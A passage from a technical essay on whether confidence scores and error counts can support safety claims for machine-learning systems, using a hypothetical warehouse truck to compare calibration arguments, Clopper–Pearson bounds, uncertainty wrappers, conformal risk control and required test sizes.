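In a two-class model, however, dividing by a constant never changes the order of the answers. If the manufacturer lowers the threshold to keep accepting the same 90% of answers, the truck makes the same mistakes, and only the printed scores change. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) formalizes this distinction by splitting a thresholded classifier's shortfall into several terms. One term measures how badly the scores rank the answers, and only a correction that can reorder the answers can reduce it.

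Confidence scores can rank outcomes fairly well and still be badly calibrated. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared a language model's stated chances of solving 87 open mathematical problems with the outcomes. The mean stated chance was 0.617, but the model solved only nine problems, or 10.3%. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. Selecting only problems that scored above a threshold would therefore improve the success rate, but the scores would be too inaccurate to use in the hazard formula.

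There is decent evidence that recalibration works on average when conditions stay the same. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports that temperature and Platt scaling, fitted on one set of examples, carried over to held-out test sets for both vision and language models. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a study of robot controllers that act on camera images and written instructions, also argues that such corrections are enough for low calibration error unless conditions change.

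"Low" here still means a percent or two, however. Kumar and colleagues also point out that Platt and temperature scaling produce a continuous range of scores, so nobody can measure how much calibration error is left. Their own method fits a smooth curve, then rounds its output to the average value in each of a fixed number of intervals. The model can then give only a limited set of scores, and an engineer can check each one. For the truck, the top score would have to be at least 0.999999, with enough test cases at that score to check it.

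A threshold also doesn't carry over from one model to another. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety argument templates for Britain's defence laboratory Dstl, compared two ways of producing confidence scores. One separated right from wrong answers well at a threshold of 0.7, while the other needed 0.9. They conclude that, because the scores aren't precisely calibrated, a safety requirement has to prescribe error rates rather than a confidence threshold. Engineers must then find a suitable threshold again each time they train the model.

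### How current models do at high scores

In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that the image classifiers of the time were systematically overconfident, and their paper popularized temperature scaling. Much of the literature still repeats the finding as if it applied to every network. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) says that significant miscalibration remains, usually as overconfidence.

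For image classifiers, that is no longer a safe assumption. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer models with three older ones on ImageNet, using 15 intervals with equal numbers of answers. The newer models were underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an error of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

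Underconfidence is harmless in a safety argument, so the model with the larger calibration error may be the better one for the truck. Recalibrating it would then remove a safety margin. Hekler and colleagues also warn against assuming that results for one kind of image hold for another. On four sets of medical images, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whatever their generation. Warehouse camera images differ from ImageNet at least as much as X-rays do, so the manufacturer has to measure its own model's calibration on its own images.

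These are still averages over all scores, and error rates above a threshold are more relevant. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports such rates for six "decision models", which choose among given options and attach a probability to the choice. It tested them on 1,273 questions and counted the errors among answers that scored 0.90 or higher.

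| Model | Answers at 0.90 or above | Share of all answers | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.13 | 877 | 69% | 15 | 1.71% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 979 | 77% | 26 | 2.66% |
| Kev 4B | 199 | 16% | 6 | 3.02% |
| Clef | 832 | 65% | 28 | 3.37% |
| Mercury Decide | 1,042 | 82% | 77 | 7.39% |
| Solar Decide | 1,017 | 80% | 110 | 10.82% |

A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 10% of these answers. Five of the six models meet that limit, and Solar Decide just misses it. Most accepted answers presumably score well above 0.90, so a model such as Mercury Decide could meet the limit and still be overconfident. The models' error rates at the same threshold differ by a factor of six.

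Language models that state their confidence in words or numbers do worse. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six laboratories to rate their answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Sol put nearly all its answers between 90 and 100, which leaves a threshold little room to separate right answers from wrong ones. Across the six, 72% of wrong answers came with a confidence of 80 or more. A provisional rescoring lowered that share to about 50%, so the exact figure is uncertain, but confident errors persisted under every scoring. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), the share of legal cases answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10 ranged from 6.7% for ChatGPT to 31.7% for Meta AI.

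None of these figures tells the manufacturer what a camera model will do at 0.999.

### Day and night

Suppose the truck's accepted answers have the claimed error rate of 0.001, with 90% of them given by day at an error rate of 0.0001 and 10% at night at an error rate of 0.0091. The average is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0091 = 0.001, as claimed, but the error rate at night is about nine times the claimed rate.

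If the truck makes decisions and accepts answers at the same rates by day and night, its hazard rate is 0.00009 per hour by day (one hazard in 11,000 hours) and about 0.008 per hour at night (one in 120). Night work accounts for 10% of the decisions but 91% of the hazards. The claim "0.0009 hazards per hour" is true over the truck's whole working life, but a cleaner who works only at night would be wrong to rely on it.

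In general, if a group of inputs makes up a share *g* of the accepted answers, its error rate can be as high as the average rate divided by *g*. A group with 10% of the answers can have an error rate ten times the average, and a group with 1% can have one a hundred times the average.

Real models behave this way. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) applied the same confidence threshold, 0.9, to one model's answers on several sets of questions. Among the accepted answers, 3.9% of 848 biology answers were wrong, compared with 7.5% of 550 on computer security and 38.1% of 21 on the scientific literature. The last sample is small, with a 95% interval from 21% to 59%, but even the lower end is more than twice the 10% error that a threshold of 0.9 should allow.

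Calibrating confidence separately for each group would repair the claim. The engineer could fit one correction for day and another for night, or set a stricter threshold after dark. The truck's software must then identify which group applies, which is easy for time of day but harder for "a person in grey overalls".

### Errors of the hazardous class

A test that pools all answers can hide dangerous errors in the same way. Suppose the supplier trained the camera model on ten classes, including "clear", "person", "pallet" and "forklift", and tested it on 100,000 answers that scored 0.999, 10,000 for each class. As calibration predicts, 100 of the answers are wrong. If 91 of those errors are among the "clear" answers, the only ones on which the truck drives, then "clear" is wrong 0.91% of the time.

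Kumar and colleagues call the pooled version *top-label* calibration, because it considers only the class with the highest score. Their *marginal* calibration checks the score of each class separately. In their example, a diagnosis system assigns 50% to a benign tumour, 10% to an aggressive one and 40% to a list of other conditions. Top-label calibration tests only the 50%, although the 10% may matter most to the patient. They note that earlier studies proposed calibration methods for many classes but measured only top-label calibration. Where researchers did measure each class, temperature scaling did worse than a method with separate constants per class, although temperature scaling had the better top-label result.

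Calibration can also differ between kinds of error within one answer. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested models that check texts for invented claims. For every model, the same confidence implied different accuracy for different types of invention. GPT-6 Sol's errors were most frequent in the highest confidence band, while only 10% of Clef's errors had a confidence of 0.9 or more.

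Aravantinos and Schlicht recommend starting with a list of specific faults. Engineers should replace "false negative" with "pedestrian missed" and "bicycle missed", and "wrong class" with "pedestrian mistaken for a car" and "car mistaken for a pedestrian". For the truck, the list might separate a standing person from one kneeling to pick something up. Each entry needs its own evidence.

Perfect calibration of the "clear" answers determines how often they are wrong, but not what share of people the model misses. Suppose that a person stands in the truck's path in 1% of decisions, or 1,000 out of 100,000. If the truck accepts 90,000 "clear" answers and 0.1% of them are wrong, the model has missed 90 people, or 9% of those in its path, while remaining perfectly calibrated. The error rate among "clear" answers depends as much on how rarely people are in the path as on how well the model detects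 them.

### People who never get a score

The truck's model classifies the whole floor ahead, so every decision has a score. Many machines instead use an *object detector*, which draws boxes around the objects it finds and gives each box a class and a score. If it draws no box, the path counts as clear, but that conclusion has no score.

For this reason, *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) defines calibration for detectors by *precision*, the share of boxes that are right. Of 100 boxes scored 0.9, 90 should be right. A detector that finds only half the people in a warehouse is still perfectly calibrated in this sense if its scores match the precision of the boxes it outputs. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) confirms that missed objects have no confidence score and need separate treatment.

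Raising a detector's threshold can also make the machine less safe, because the detector misses more people even as it raises fewer false alarms. If the truck ignores boxes below 0.999, it ignores every person the detector found with a score of 0.99. An argument that "the system acts only on confident detections" therefore doesn't show that the machine is safer.

Detectors miss some people before any threshold applies. They usually propose several overlapping boxes for one object and delete all but the highest-scoring one. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) explains that if a badly placed box scores higher than a well-placed one, the detector deletes the well-placed box and the object counts as missed. Bloomfield and colleagues found that the best average recall (the share of real objects found) on a standard set of photographs was 0.69 at the time. They judged this at least ten times too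 weak for a system that relies on the detector alone.

*A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) proposes a definition that covers missed objects. Every part of the image, including the empty parts, must have a box whose score, possibly 0, matches the chance that an object is there. A hazard claim needs this definition, which turns the detector back into something like the truck's classifier, with an answer for every patch of floor. The paper notes that the weaker definition, which considers only the boxes the detector returns, ignores missed objects.

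### Guarantees for a single decision

Someone who steps in front of the truck wants to know the chance of an error in that one decision, not the average over a shift. Calibration for each individual input would provide it. For most scenes that chance is 0 or 1, because a person is either there or not, and a model with fixed weights always gives the same answer to the same image. It falls in between only for unclear images, such as those taken through a greasy lens. Scores calibrated this way would therefore come close to showing which of the model's answers are wrong.

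No test can establish such a guarantee without further assumptions, as two hypothetical warehouses show. In the first, every image that the model calls "clear" has an independent 0.001 chance of hiding a person each time it appears. In the second, one in 1,000 of these images were picked at random in advance; they always hide a person, and the others never do. If no image occurs twice, any given test result is as likely in one warehouse as in the other.

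Suppose a method guarantees, at the 95% confidence level, an upper limit on the error chance of each single image in any warehouse. For the bad images in the second warehouse, the limit has to be 1. The method can't distinguish an untested bad image from an untested good one, so it must give at least 95% of all new images a limit of 1, which is always correct but useless. It must do the same in the first warehouse, because the test results look the same there.

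The proof fails if we assume that similar images have similar error chances, but then somebody has to defend that assumption. Kumar and colleagues describe the same obstacle for scores. We can't estimate the frequency at each exact score without assuming that the curve from scores to frequencies is smooth, and nobody can verify that assumption in practice.

Some published guarantees that appear to be about individual inputs are about averages over groups of inputs. Park and colleagues compute an interval for the model's true confidence in each input and prove that, with high probability, the intervals are correct for all inputs at once. They define an input's true confidence as the share of right answers among all inputs whose scores fall into the same bin, so a scene of a bright aisle and a scene of a dark one get the same interval if they share a bin.

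In practice, calibration can be guaranteed for groups instead of individuals, and Park and colleagues' construction extends to this easily. They use 20 bins and allow a 1% chance that at least one interval is wrong, so each bin may fail with a probability of 0.05%. An engineer who also splits the data into 40 combinations of aisle and lighting gets 800 cells and allows each one 0.00125%. The stricter allowance widens the intervals only slightly, but every cell needs its own test cases. Researchers call the version with many overlapping groups *multicalibration*. Its guarantee covers only the groups on the list, so it covers people in grey overalls as a group only if someone included them.

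Other replies change the correction or the choice of accepted answers. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* corrects a detector's scores according to the position and size of the box, so that a small figure at the edge of the image is no longer averaged with a large one in the middle. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) has the system reject inputs whose score is unreliable, not only those with a low score. It proves that some rule can keep a chosen share of the inputs with a typical calibration error no larger than that of the full set. However, the rule in the proof uses the true error at each score, which an engineer can only estimate.

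### When a planner chooses among the answers

So far the truck has accepted every answer above the threshold. Real machines often have a *planner*, a program that chooses among several possible actions and may use information that the score leaves out. The planner's choices then form a separate group with its own error rate.

Suppose that answers scoring 0.9995 have an error rate of 0.0005, as calibration requires. Four fifths of them come from storage aisles, where the error rate is 0.0001, and one fifth from the aisle past the packing tables, where it is 0.0021. The planner chooses short routes when it can, and the short route goes past the packing tables. If the planner always takes that route when the model reports it clear, the error rate among the answers it uses is 0.0021, more than four times what the score implies, even though the model and its calibration haven't changed.

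A planner that uses only scores can cause the same trouble. Suppose it compares five aisles and takes the one with the highest score. If a reflective floor inflates the scores in one aisle and the model is slightly underconfident in the others, the model may still pass the pooled test. But the planner will choose the reflective aisle more often than the others because its scores are too high. Choosing the highest score is harmless only if the model is calibrated in each aisle and the other aisles' scores carry no information about whether the chosen aisle is clear.

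Acting on the answers also changes what the machine sees next. Park and colleagues dealt with this in their robot simulation by setting the threshold with images from runs of the robot's own driving program, taken at the first unsafe moment of each run. Their runs end as soon as the check stops the robot, so the check never leads it into scenes that the recorded runs lacked. The warehouse truck, however, drives on after it stops. It will meet scenes that follow a stop, such as people who have walked up to see why it is standing there, and a test recorded without the threshold won't contain them.

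Predicting further ahead makes calibration worse. Mao and colleagues estimate the chance that a camera-controlled car stays on its track for a number of future frames. One of their designs predicts the coming images and then judges whether they are safe. Small prediction errors build up until the predicted images no longer resemble the training data, and the estimated safety probabilities lose their calibration. To counter this, they adapt the judging network during use.

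The manufacturer can deal with the selection effect by testing on the answers that the complete truck drives on, with its planner and threshold running. It can then also count the wrong answers directly, and rules like those in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) turn that count into a bound that doesn't require calibrated scores.

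## Measuring the error rate above the threshold directly

The truck's hazard formula uses the error rate among accepted answers, which calibration lets the manufacturer infer from the scores. The manufacturer can instead measure this rate directly by fixing the threshold, running the model on labelled test images, and calculating the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong. The scores then only determine which answers the truck accepts, so a score of 0.999 doesn't have to mean one error in a thousand.

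Dong and Shinnou (2026) take this view of language models that answer questions in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. They use the score to rank answers by reliability and don't require it to be calibrated. The bound on the error rate holds even if the ranking is useless. If the scores were random numbers, the accepted answers would be wrong about as often as the rest, and counting the errors would reveal this. A good ranking lets the system accept more answers at the same error rate.

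### Counting the faults that the threshold catches

Aravantinos and Schlicht reach a similar position from hardware safety, where a fault is either present or absent and a continuous score is only a tool for detecting it. They consider it very hard to check whether the score itself is realistic. Test images have no label for the right amount of uncertainty, and rerunning the network on the same image gives the same answer, so there is no spread of outcomes to compare with the score. They propose instead measuring the share of wrong answers that the threshold catches, which ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, calls *diagnostic coverage*.

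Suppose the truck's test contains 100,000 decisions, and a person stands in the path in 1,000 of them. The model answers "clear" in 50 of those 1,000 cases, and 45 of the 50 wrong answers score below 0.999, so the truck stops. The diagnostic coverage is 90%, and the truck accepts the other five wrong answers. If it accepts 90,000 answers in all, its accepted error rate in the test is 5 in 90,000, or about 0.000056.

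Diagnostic coverage alone doesn't give a hazard rate. If a worse model makes 500 such errors, a threshold with the same 90% coverage lets 50 through. A threshold so high that the truck never moves has 100% coverage. Coverage is also hard to measure precisely, because a good model makes few errors to measure it on. If the threshold catches 45 of 50 errors, the manufacturer can claim only about 80% coverage at the 95% confidence level. For the same reason, Kläs and colleagues credited their stop-sign check with lower coverage than they measured in the test.

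*Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) defines two measures that depend on both the model's errors and the threshold. Of all cases, the *remaining error rate* is the share in which the model's score reaches the threshold and its answer is wrong, and the *remaining accuracy rate* is the share in which the score reaches the threshold and the answer is right. The two rates add up to the share of answers accepted.

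Both are shares of all cases, so a reader who mistakes the remaining error rate for the accepted error rate will underestimate how often accepted answers are wrong. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Henne and colleagues could cut the remaining error rate from almost 12% to 2% by letting the remaining accuracy rate fall to 75%. The system then accepts 77% of the images and gets 2.6% of those wrong (2 ÷ 77).

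For the truck, the remaining error rate is the more convenient of the two. It equals the accepted share times the accepted error rate, so the hazard formula becomes shorter:

hazard rate = *D* × remaining error rate × *h*.

Since *D* × *h* is 1 per hour for the truck, its target requires a remaining error rate of at most one in a million decisions.

Henne and colleagues also found some evidence that a badly calibrated confidence score can still be useful. They compared five ways of producing a score, including one in which the network learns to estimate its own reliability during training. This method often gave low scores to right answers, so it was badly calibrated, but on CIFAR-10 it had the second-best trade-off between remaining error and remaining accuracy. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this method used a larger network than the others. The best method on all three data sets,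 which averages several separately trained networks, was also the best calibrated.

### The exact bound

An observed error rate is only an estimate. If the test finds no errors among 90,000 accepted answers, the true rate may still be one in 50,000. The procedure for turning a count into a bound has four steps:

1. Freeze the model and the threshold.
2. Run the model on test cases that nobody used to train it or to choose the threshold, drawn independently from the mix of cases the truck will meet.
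3. Count the accepted answers, *n*, and the wrong ones among them, *k*.
4. Compute the highest error rate that is still compatible with so few errors.

For the last step, the usual choice is the bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. At the 95% confidence level, it is the error rate *p* at which a test of *n* answers would produce *k* or fewer errors only 5% of the time. In a formula, *p* solves

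Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* answers out of *n*. With no errors at all, only the first term is left, and (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound of roughly 3 ÷ *n*. A spreadsheet can compute the general case as a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*.

Dong and Shinnou show why the formula applies to a system with a threshold. Every test case is either rejected, accepted and right, or accepted and wrong. If the cases are drawn independently from the same distribution, then for any given number of accepted cases, each has the same independent chance of being wrong, equal to the true error rate among accepted cases. This argument doesn't rely on any property of the scores.

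The next table shows the bound for the truck if it accepts 90,000 of 100,000 test decisions.

| Wrong accepted answers | Observed error rate | Upper bound at the 95% level | Hazards per hour at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.000033 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 0.000011 | 0.000053 | 0.000047 |
| 5 | 0.000056 | 0.000117 | 0.000105 |
| 20 | 0.000222 | 0.000323 | 0.00029 |

With five errors, the bound on the hazard rate is about a ninth of the 0.0009 per hour that the calibration argument gave for the same threshold. This bound is also better founded, because it depends on counted errors rather than on what a score means. But even if the test found no errors, the bound would still be 30 times the target.

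The choice of formula matters a great deal at such low rates. Dong and Shinnou also offer a simpler bound, the Hoeffding bound, which adds a margin of √(ln 20 ÷ 2*n*) to the observed rate, where *n* is the number of accepted answers. For 90,000 accepted answers without an error, it gives 0.0041, more than 100 times the exact bound, because the margin doesn't shrink when errors are rare. They tested both bounds on a set of trivia questions, with a target of 5% wrong answers and 100 random splits of the data. For six of the seven language models, the Hoeffding bound found no acceptable threshold in any split. The exact bound found one in at least one split for all seven models, though for one model it did so only once.

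### Choosing the threshold on the same data

The procedure assumes that the threshold was fixed before the count. In practice, engineers try several and keep the one that performs best, which favours thresholds that had few errors in that test by chance. Suppose the manufacturer tries 20 thresholds, all with true error rates slightly too high. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the 20 results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be up to about 64%. The thresholds are tested on overlapping data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

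The standard correction divides the permitted chance of failure among the candidate thresholds. For a 95% confidence level and 20 thresholds, each threshold has to pass at the 99.75% level, which keeps the chance that any of the 20 bounds is false to at most 5%. When errors are rare, the bound grows slowly with the number of candidates. For a test without errors, it rises from 3 ÷ *n* to about 6 ÷ *n* with 20 candidates, and to about 10 ÷ *n* with 1,000.

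Geifman and El-Yaniv published an algorithm of this kind for deep networks in 2017. The user sets a tolerable error rate and a confidence level. The algorithm computes a binomial bound with the correction for each candidate threshold. Among the thresholds whose bound is no higher than the tolerable rate, it selects the one that accepts the most answers. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, apply it to software that identifies molecules from mass spectra. They warn against setting the threshold so that the error rate on held-out data just matches the target, because chance variation can then push the rate on new data above it.

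Learn Then Test is a more general method. It starts from the hypothesis that a candidate setting is unsafe and approves the setting only if a statistical test rejects that hypothesis, again with a correction for the number of settings. It isn't limited to thresholds, so an engineer can use it to choose, for example, one of two cameras and one of five braking distances.

Software can easily omit a correction that the theorem behind it requires. Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for a list of thresholds fixed beforehand, with the permitted chance of failure divided among them. But the algorithm they print treats every score in the data as a candidate and gives each one the full permitted chance of failure. They justify this by *fixed-sequence testing*, which needs no correction because it tests candidates in a set order and stops at the first failure. The printed algorithm instead runs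 through all the scores and keeps the last one that passes. If it did stop at the first failure, it would stop at the first candidate, which covers only the single most confident answer. Even if that answer is right, it shows only that the error rate is at most 0.95, at 95% confidence.

Most of their results stayed below the target anyway. One exception, the language model Vicuna-13B, seems to be the effect of lucky selection. It met the 5% target in only 14 of 100 random splits, and in those 14 its error rate on the other half of the data averaged 5.5%.

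The cleanest solution for the truck is to choose the threshold on one set of images and count errors on another, so that no correction is necessary. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, split the data into three parts: one for training, one for listing candidate settings, and one, used only once, for the bounds. Their method also gives a lower bound on the share of cases the system accepts, which stops a developer from meeting the error target with a system that hardly ever acts.

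A choice of rules also makes a vendor's claim harder to refute. Suppose a vendor claims that, with some rule from an agreed menu, its model can accept at least 90% of inputs and make errors on at most 10% of those it accepts. An assessor has to show that every rule on the menu fails, because the vendor could switch to any that doesn't. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, study a test that rejects the claim only if each rule fails its own test. This test needs no correction for the number of rules, because if the claim is true, at least one rule meets it, and the test can wrongly reject the claim only by wrongly rejecting that rule.

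The menu still costs data. If each rule accepts up to *K* separate intervals of scores, the number of test cases grows roughly in proportion to

*K* × (1 − κ) ÷ (κ × γ²),

where κ is the share of inputs the system must accept and γ is how far the true error rate lies above the claimed one. Doubling the number of intervals about doubles the test, and halving the gap quadruples it. A higher required share makes the audit cheaper, because the vendor then has less room to hide errors among the rejected answers. In simulations with four intervals, the menu cost 4.4 times less at a required share of 90% than at 50%.

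The formula holds only for error targets well above zero, so assessors can't use it to decide how large an audit of the truck should be. But it gives them a reason to insist on a single threshold, which accepts one interval of scores, instead of several separate score ranges.

### Uncertainty wrappers

A single bound for all accepted answers averages over conditions, which is the same weakness that the day and night example showed in the calibration argument. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Germany have developed a method that counts errors separately for different circumstances. They call it an *uncertainty wrapper* because it surrounds the model and treats it as a black box. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how it works.

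Engineers list factors that could make an input harder, such as rain, a dirty lens or distance, and give the system a way to measure each, for example a rain sensor. They then run the model on labelled data and fit a *decision tree*, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about these factors that sorts the cases into groups, called *leaves*, with similar error rates. On a separate set of representative data, they count the errors in each leaf and compute an upper bound on its error rate at a chosen confidence level. In operation, the wrapper uses the tree to find the leaf for each input and reports that leaf's bound as the uncertainty of the answer. Another component estimates the chance that the system is outside its operating scope, for example from its GPS position, and the wrapper combines this estimate with the leaf's bound.

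For the truck, a small tree might look like this:

| Circumstances | Test cases | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean lens, bright aisle | 40,000 | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.00023 |
| Clean lens, dim aisle | 8,000 | 8 | 0.001 | 0.0018 |
| Dirty lens | 2,000 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.0085 |

If the truck may act only when the bound is below 0.001, it drives in bright aisles with a clean lens and stops everywhere else. An assessor can read this rule and dispute it, which isn't possible with the internal computation of a neural network. The confidence level applies to each leaf's bound separately, so to claim that all three bounds are true together at the 95% level, the manufacturer has to compute each at about 98.3%.

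The tree in the example is too coarse to be useful, since the truck would never move in a dim aisle, even when the floor is obviously empty. Adding leaves would help, but it would also leave less test data in each one and loosen the bounds. The manufacturer could also combine the two methods by keeping the score threshold and counting only the accepted answers in each leaf.

A tree also has hard boundaries. A pedestrian at 14.9 metres may fall into one leaf and a pedestrian at 15.1 metres into another, with a very different bound. Gerber and colleagues point out that these jumps can be unintuitive but don't invalidate the statistics. They tried five smoother replacements on pedestrian detection in simulated traffic, including *random forests*, which average many trees. All five softened the jumps but were harder to interpret and slower to run, and their estimates were better in some respects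 and worse in others. In a safety case, an assessor has to follow the argument, which is a good reason to prefer the plain tree.

### What conformal risk control bounds

Conformal risk control also sets a threshold from labelled examples without calibrated scores. It extends conformal prediction from missed answers to other kinds of loss. The engineer defines a loss for each case, which must never go down as the system accepts more answers, and a limit α for the average loss. For a system that acts or declines to act, the loss is 1 if an action is harmful and the system carries it out, and 0 otherwise. With *n* labelled cases, the method chooses the most permissive threshold for which

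(number of harmful actions carried out + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

Adding 1 counts the next, unseen case as if it were harmful. If that case comes from the same mix as the labelled ones, it is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1 cases, so its expected loss is at most α.

Yu and Liu emphasise that this limit applies to the expected loss over all cases, including those the system rejected, and not to the error rate among accepted ones. With 1,000 labelled cases and a limit of 5%, the formula allows 49 harmful actions. The guarantee holds whether the system carried out 900 actions, of which 5.4% were harmful, or only 200, of which 24.5% were harmful.

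*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to software agents that operate a mobile phone for a user by tapping, typing and swiping. One model, the Guardian, scores the risk of each proposed step. The agent carries out steps that score at or below a threshold set by conformal risk control. A second model, the Diagnostician, reviews the rest and can abort a step, ask the user to confirm it, or have the agent reconsider.

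Their formula bounds the chance that a proposed step is both harmful and carried out. They say this means that, with a limit of 1%, on average "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful". That doesn't follow, because autonomous actions are only the steps that the agent carries out. If the limit is α and the agent carries out a share *a* of the proposed steps, up to α ÷ *a* of its actions could be harmful. At 1%, that is 1.1% if the agent carries out 90% of the steps, but 10% if it carries out one in ten. The gap widens as a user tightens the limit, because a stricter threshold lets fewer steps through.

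The two rates also differ in Feng and colleagues' own results. On 150 phone tasks designed to tempt an agent into harm, 4.37% of all steps were harmful and carried out, while 5.34% of the steps carried out were harmful. In separate experiments on the parts of the system, they used a limit of 5%, which only the first rate would meet.

One of those experiments shows another gap. At the threshold conformal risk control chose, the rate of harmful steps carried out with the Diagnostician in place was 5.67%, above the limit. In a separate experiment at the same threshold, the rate was 2.42%, and the agent carried out a smaller share of the steps. The difference is probably because the Diagnostician let some rejected steps go ahead. The guarantee covers steps that pass the threshold, so harm from steps the fallback allows is additional.

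Conformal risk control nevertheless bounds the right quantity for a hazard rate, the chance that a decision is both wrong and accepted. This is the remaining error rate, and it is the only information about the model that the truck's short formula needs. The manufacturer could set α to one in a million, but conformal risk control would then require at least 999,999 labelled cases, even if none were harmful.

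The guarantee is weaker than a Clopper–Pearson bound in one respect that matters for a safety case, because it holds only on average over repeated choices of the threshold, each with new data. In some of those repetitions the true rate will be above α, and the method gives no estimate of how often. An assessor who wants 95% confidence in this particular truck, with this threshold, needs a bound with a confidence level.

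Yu and Liu show how to bound the accepted error rate itself. They assign 1 − α to each accepted wrong answer, −α to each accepted right answer, and 0 to each rejected answer. The average of these values is below zero exactly when the accepted error rate is below α, so one can test this with a confidence bound on the average, without dividing by the uncertain number of accepted answers.

### Objections to counting

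Dong and Shinnou's proof assumes that the model stays fixed, so the manufacturer has to redo the bound after each retraining. This is a serious burden if the manufacturer updates its camera model every month. The calibration argument has the same problem, since retraining can change the calibration as easily as the error rate.

The manufacturer can also test a new version on the same images, without labelling anything again, as long as nobody has used the images or the results to improve the model. If it tests ten versions prepared in advance and wants all ten bounds to be true together at the 95% level, it can compute each at 99.5%, which raises the bound for a test with no errors from 3 ÷ *n* to about 5.3 ÷ *n*. Once engineers study the failures and train the next version to avoid them, the results on those images are biased in that version's favour, and the manufacturer needs fresh images.

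Another objection is that the bound doesn't give the error chance of a single decision. It is the same for a sharp image of an empty aisle and a blurred one that barely passed the threshold. But the target for the truck is a rate per hour, which requires an average over decisions. Calibration can't guarantee the error chance of an individual image either, though it does let a planner compare an answer scored 0.9991 with one scored 0.99999. To use such differences, the manufacturer has to show that they correspond to different error rates, for example by counting errors separately in several score ranges or in the leaves of a wrapper.

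The hardest limitation to answer is that an error count can't be extrapolated. The calibration argument implied a lower hazard rate for every increase in the threshold, down to 0.00000035 per hour at 0.999999. With counting, raising the threshold stops lowering the bound on the hazard rate once no accepted answers are wrong. Suppose the truck makes no errors among accepted answers in 100,000 test decisions. At a threshold of 0.999, it accepts 90,000 of them, and the bound on the accepted error rate is 3 in 90,000. At 0.999999, it accepts 35,000, and the bound is 3 in 35,000. The accepted share cancels in the hazard formula, so both thresholds give the same bound of 0.00003 hazards per hour, and only a larger test can lower it.

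## How many test cases a low error rate needs

The manufacturer can calculate in advance how many test cases it needs.

### The zero-error rule

To claim at the 95% confidence level that the accepted error rate is at most ε, the manufacturer turns the exact bound round. It solves (1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05 for *n*, the number of independent accepted answers that the model must get right:

*n* = ln 20 ÷ (−ln(1 − ε)) ≈ 3 ÷ ε.

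Statisticians call this the "rule of three". If the test contains errors, the binomial bound replaces the 3 with a larger number. The table shows how many accepted answers the manufacturer then needs in total.

| Errors in the test | To claim one in 1,000 | To claim one in 10,000 | To claim one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 | 4.7 million |
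| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10,500 | 105,000 | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 17,000 | 170,000 | 17.0 million |

The manufacturer has to choose its row before the test starts. Suppose it plans for 3 million answers, finds one error, and extends the test to 4.7 million. A model exactly at the limit can now pass either with no errors in the first 3 million answers or with one error there and none in the extension, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

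The truck is allowed about 1.1 errors per million accepted answers, so it needs about 2.7 million accepted answers without an error to show that it meets this limit. It accepts 90% of its answers, so that takes 3 million decisions. One truck making 100 decisions an hour would need 30,000 hours, or almost three and a half years of driving day and night. A single error raises the requirement to 4.3 million accepted answers.

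### Why the margin matters more than the number of groups

These are the smallest tests that can support the claim, and a model that meets the limit can still fail them. If the truck's true error rate is half the limit, 2.7 million accepted answers will be error-free only 22% of the time. Even at a tenth of the limit, they will be error-free only 74% of the time.

A manufacturer whose model's error rate is a tenth of the limit needs 4.3 million accepted answers, with one error allowed, to have at least an 80% chance of passing. If the error rate is half the limit, the manufacturer needs about 17.5 million, with 12 errors allowed. At nine tenths of the limit, it needs more than 500 million.

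Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate the same kind of requirement for systems whose reliability must be certified separately for each group of cases, such as each tool a software agent can use. In their main example, at least 90% of accepted answers must be right, and the true error rate is 5%. They allow a 5% chance that any certificate is false, and want each group to have an 80% chance of being certified. The last column shows their figures multiplied by the number of groups.

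| Groups | Accepted cases per group | Accepted cases in all |
|---|---|---|
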